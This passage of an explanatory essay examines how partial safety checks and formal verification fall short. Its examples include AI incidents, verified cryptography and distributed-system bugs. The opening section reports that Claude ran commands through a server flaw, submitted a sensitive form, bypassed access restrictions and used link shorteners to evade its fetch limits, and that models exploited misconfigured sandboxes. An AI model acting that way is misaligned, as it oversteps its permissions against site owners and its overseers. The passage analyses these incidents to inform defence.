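Real incidents give a rougher test of what partial checks cover. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and servers, some run by American government agencies. The company judged their impact minimal. It gave few details, to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organisations' systems, so one can match the actions to checks only in general terms.

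| What Claude did | A check that might have stopped it | What could still get past the check |
|---|---|---|
| used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | a list of sites the agent may contact | the same flaw on a permitted site |
| submitted a sensitive form on a real website | a rule that a person must approve every form | a form that the tool doesn't recognise as one |
| worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | a verified access check on the website | a route to the data that the specification left out |
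| used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool | a rule that applies to the final address as well as the first | a permitted site that passes on forbidden pages |

Memory safety would have been little help in these four cases. It might have removed the flaw in the first, but only if that flaw was a memory error, and many ways of running commands on someone else's server don't involve one. The other three could have happened even if every program involved had been free of memory errors.

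Rules on tool calls look more useful, provided that someone thinks of the right ones. Suppose a rule blocks one website, and Claude follows a shortened link that points to a different site, which forwards the request to the blocked one. A gateway that checks only the first address applies the rule correctly and still lets Claude reach the blocked site. The thief who split $27,000 into three payments exploited the same kind of gap.

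With a broader boundary, developers need less foresight about what a model might do. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Without that access, none of the four actions could have reached a real site, whatever Claude tried. But the company can't do the same for customers who want Claude to book a flight or look something up.

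Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through records of recent evaluations for signs that a model had escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. Where the company had used its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources it was not supposed to access. It did find that people had set up some sandboxes wrongly and that models had made use of the mistakes, though without compromising any outside system. These sandboxes had no formal proof of security, but a proof would not have prevented such mistakes unless it also covered the settings.

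The company added a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can miss attempts, but it is broad enough that it may catch one nobody wrote a rule against. The sandbox is narrower and more dependable, so each covers some of the other's weaknesses.

### Correct code and weak mathematics

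In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so even a perfect implementation has them.

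*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) states clearly what its proofs do and don't guarantee. They show that the Rust code computes what the published standard requires and never panics, assuming that the compiler is correct and that the formal specification faithfully captures the standard. They don't cover side channels, such as a secret that leaks through the time a calculation takes, or show that the standard is hard to break.

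A toy version of an old method for agreeing on secret keys shows the difference. Alice picks a secret number, 5, raises 2 to that power, divides by 13 and sends the remainder. Since 2⁵ is 32, she sends 6. A verified program is certain to send 6, given its assumptions. An eavesdropper who wants the secret has to work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 6. With 13 that takes a few seconds. With a prime hundreds of digits long nobody has published a fast way to do it on an ordinary computer, but nobody has proved that none exists. If somebody found one, the program would go on computing the right remainder, and the eavesdropper would go on reading the messages. (Since the two companies named no algorithms, this is not a claim about which ones are weak.)

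Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using Claude had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. No production system was at risk. A proof that a program follows the HAWK design exactly would not have protected against the attack.

In terms of the previous formula, the model was wrong from the start. Daily renewals wouldn't have helped, and neither would a monitor that compares the program's output with the standard, because the output was right.

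The remedy is to use different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI say the post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards body, rest on different principles and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027. But the programs that implement the standards are newer than the ones they replace, and some of the verified ones have had problems too.

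### False assurance

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities that had escaped formal verification in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. libcrux includes code for two of the new post-quantum standards. Nine of the 13 were in code that nobody had verified. One of these nine, a mix-up over the order in which processors store bytes, caused decryption failures in the Signal app's post-quantum encryption. The other four vulnerabilities were in the specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false proof.

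Kobeissi's title refers to the gap between what people claim for verified software and what the proofs cover. Bhargavan (2026) gave the view of Cryspen, the company that develops libcrux, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He agreed that such guarantees must be stated precisely and said the company was revising its documentation. He also wrote, in February, that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's count of 13, with four in verified specifications and proofs, comes from a later revision.

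Bhargavan's account of HACL*, the older library that Firefox uses, is more encouraging. Its developers found mistakes in the specifications twice in nine years. More often, users found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which is about 1,800 lines long, compared with 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from the verified source. So a little over 1 per cent of the code caused a large share of the problems. Bhargavan considers manual review and testing as essential for verified libraries as for any others.

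False assurance does harm when it leads people to skip that work, so a weaker claim might leave a program safer. In the earlier example, the program has 100 flaws and the checker removes all 70 memory errors. Suppose ordinary testing would catch half of the other 30. If the team uses both, 15 flaws remain and the attacker succeeds 79 per cent of the time. If the team hears "verified" and stops testing, 30 flaws remain and the attacker succeeds 96 per cent of the time.

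Disclosing what the proofs cover seems to help. Kobeissi compared libcrux with a verified cryptographic library from AWS and found that both projects had the same types of failure but that their developers handled them very differently. The practices that mattered were documenting the proofs' coverage, telling users about it, and rerunning the proofs automatically.

### Attackers who look elsewhere

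Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols of three research systems in which several computers cooperate to keep data consistent. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. But they found 16 bugs elsewhere: 11 in the thin layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

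One of the 11 let a client insert an extra command into a request. The server read commands as lines of text, so a client could ask for an item whose name contained a line break followed by a second command. The server then treated the one request as two and gave later requests the wrong answers. The proof covered how the server handled each command, but not how it split the text into commands.

An attacker who knows this would ignore the protocols and attack the connecting layer. The calculation with 100 flaws assumed that the chance of finding each remaining flaw stays at 0.1. If the attacker stops looking for memory errors and spends the time saved on the other 30 flaws, that chance might double to 0.2. The probability of a breach would then be 1 − 0.8³⁰, or about 99.9 per cent, which eliminates even the small gain.

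It is harder to tell how far real attackers behave like this, because the bug studies show where flaws are but don't measure how criminals spend their time. Memory errors have fallen below 20 per cent of vulnerabilities on Android, so most of the flaws that people find there are already of other kinds. That would happen even if nobody changed where they looked.

A sound guarantee for a narrow property probably makes it easier for attackers to shift to other flaws, because everyone knows which flaws are absent. A broad checker doesn't give attackers that information. But defenders can also use a narrow guarantee to decide where to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that skips the verified parts and focuses on the code around them, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

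### Layers that fail together

The usual answer is to add more layers. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n times, and their failures are independent, both fail at once at most once in n² times. If the first checker misses 30 of the 100 flaws and a second misses 30 per cent of those, 9 remain, and a third with the same miss rate leaves about 3. The chance of a breach falls from 96 per cent to 61 per cent and then to 27 per cent, but it stays at 96 per cent if all three checkers miss the same 30 flaws.

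Infer and Pulse-X, which found mostly different bugs in OpenSSL, suggest that even quite similar tools can have different blind spots.

But layers that rely on the same information tend to fail together. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives the example of a verifying compiler whose faulty code generator turns correct source code into wrong machine code. Code review and the proof both miss the fault because they check the source code. Random testing can catch it because it runs the compiled program. Random testing has also found errors in verification tools, including 50 bugs in Frama-C, an analyser for C programs.

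*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an error that both a proof and a set of tests missed. AI agents had written verified code for FrodoKEM, a post-quantum method for exchanging keys that comes in several sizes. One routine packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The specification contained the same mistake, so the proof succeeded. The standard test examples for the smallest size also passed. Only the examples for the larger sizes exposed the error, because their expected answers did not come from the agents' reading of the standard.

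The town's grid can fail in the same way. Suppose the gatekeeper and the monitor both read the battery's charge from one meter, which shows 30 megawatt-hours when the battery holds 20. The gatekeeper accepts an output of 40, as before. If demand stays at 60, the battery is empty after an hour, and a blackout follows in the second hour. The monitor raises no alarm, because demand never left the model's range and the meter still shows some charge. Adding another meter to check the first would help the town more than adding another proof.

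Cryptographers apply the same idea when they combine an old method of agreeing on keys with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. The two methods use different mathematics, so a discovery like December's is unlikely to break both. Combining two verified implementations of the old method would not give this protection, because an attack on the method itself would break both at once.

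### Whether "guarantee" is the right word

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend defence in depth. They want developers to use low-effort methods such as evaluations now and add stronger ones as these become feasible, since nobody knows when AI systems will become dangerously capable. They also expect proofs to take less effort per system over time, because developers can reuse a specification and a verifier across many systems but must repeat a full set of evaluations for each new one.

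Critics reply that a plan with monitors, backups and several imperfect layers is ordinary safety engineering and shouldn't be called "guaranteed safe". Even a real guarantee can need monitoring, though some of these critics say it would make monitoring pointless. The town's proof, for example, depends on demand staying within the model's range, and the monitor checks that it does.

The complaint about the name is harder to answer. Mathematicians will understand that "guaranteed" is conditional, but a grid operator or a minister may not, and even specialists have overlooked the limits of proofs in verified cryptography. The name does serious harm if it causes a project to lose its testers.

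Other branches of engineering manage without a complete guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. A modern bridge still comes with a load limit. ARIA's request for proofs under clearly stated assumptions is closer to a load limit than to a promise of safety. For the town, the equivalent limit would state the range of demand, how fast the station can raise its output, and when somebody last checked the meter.
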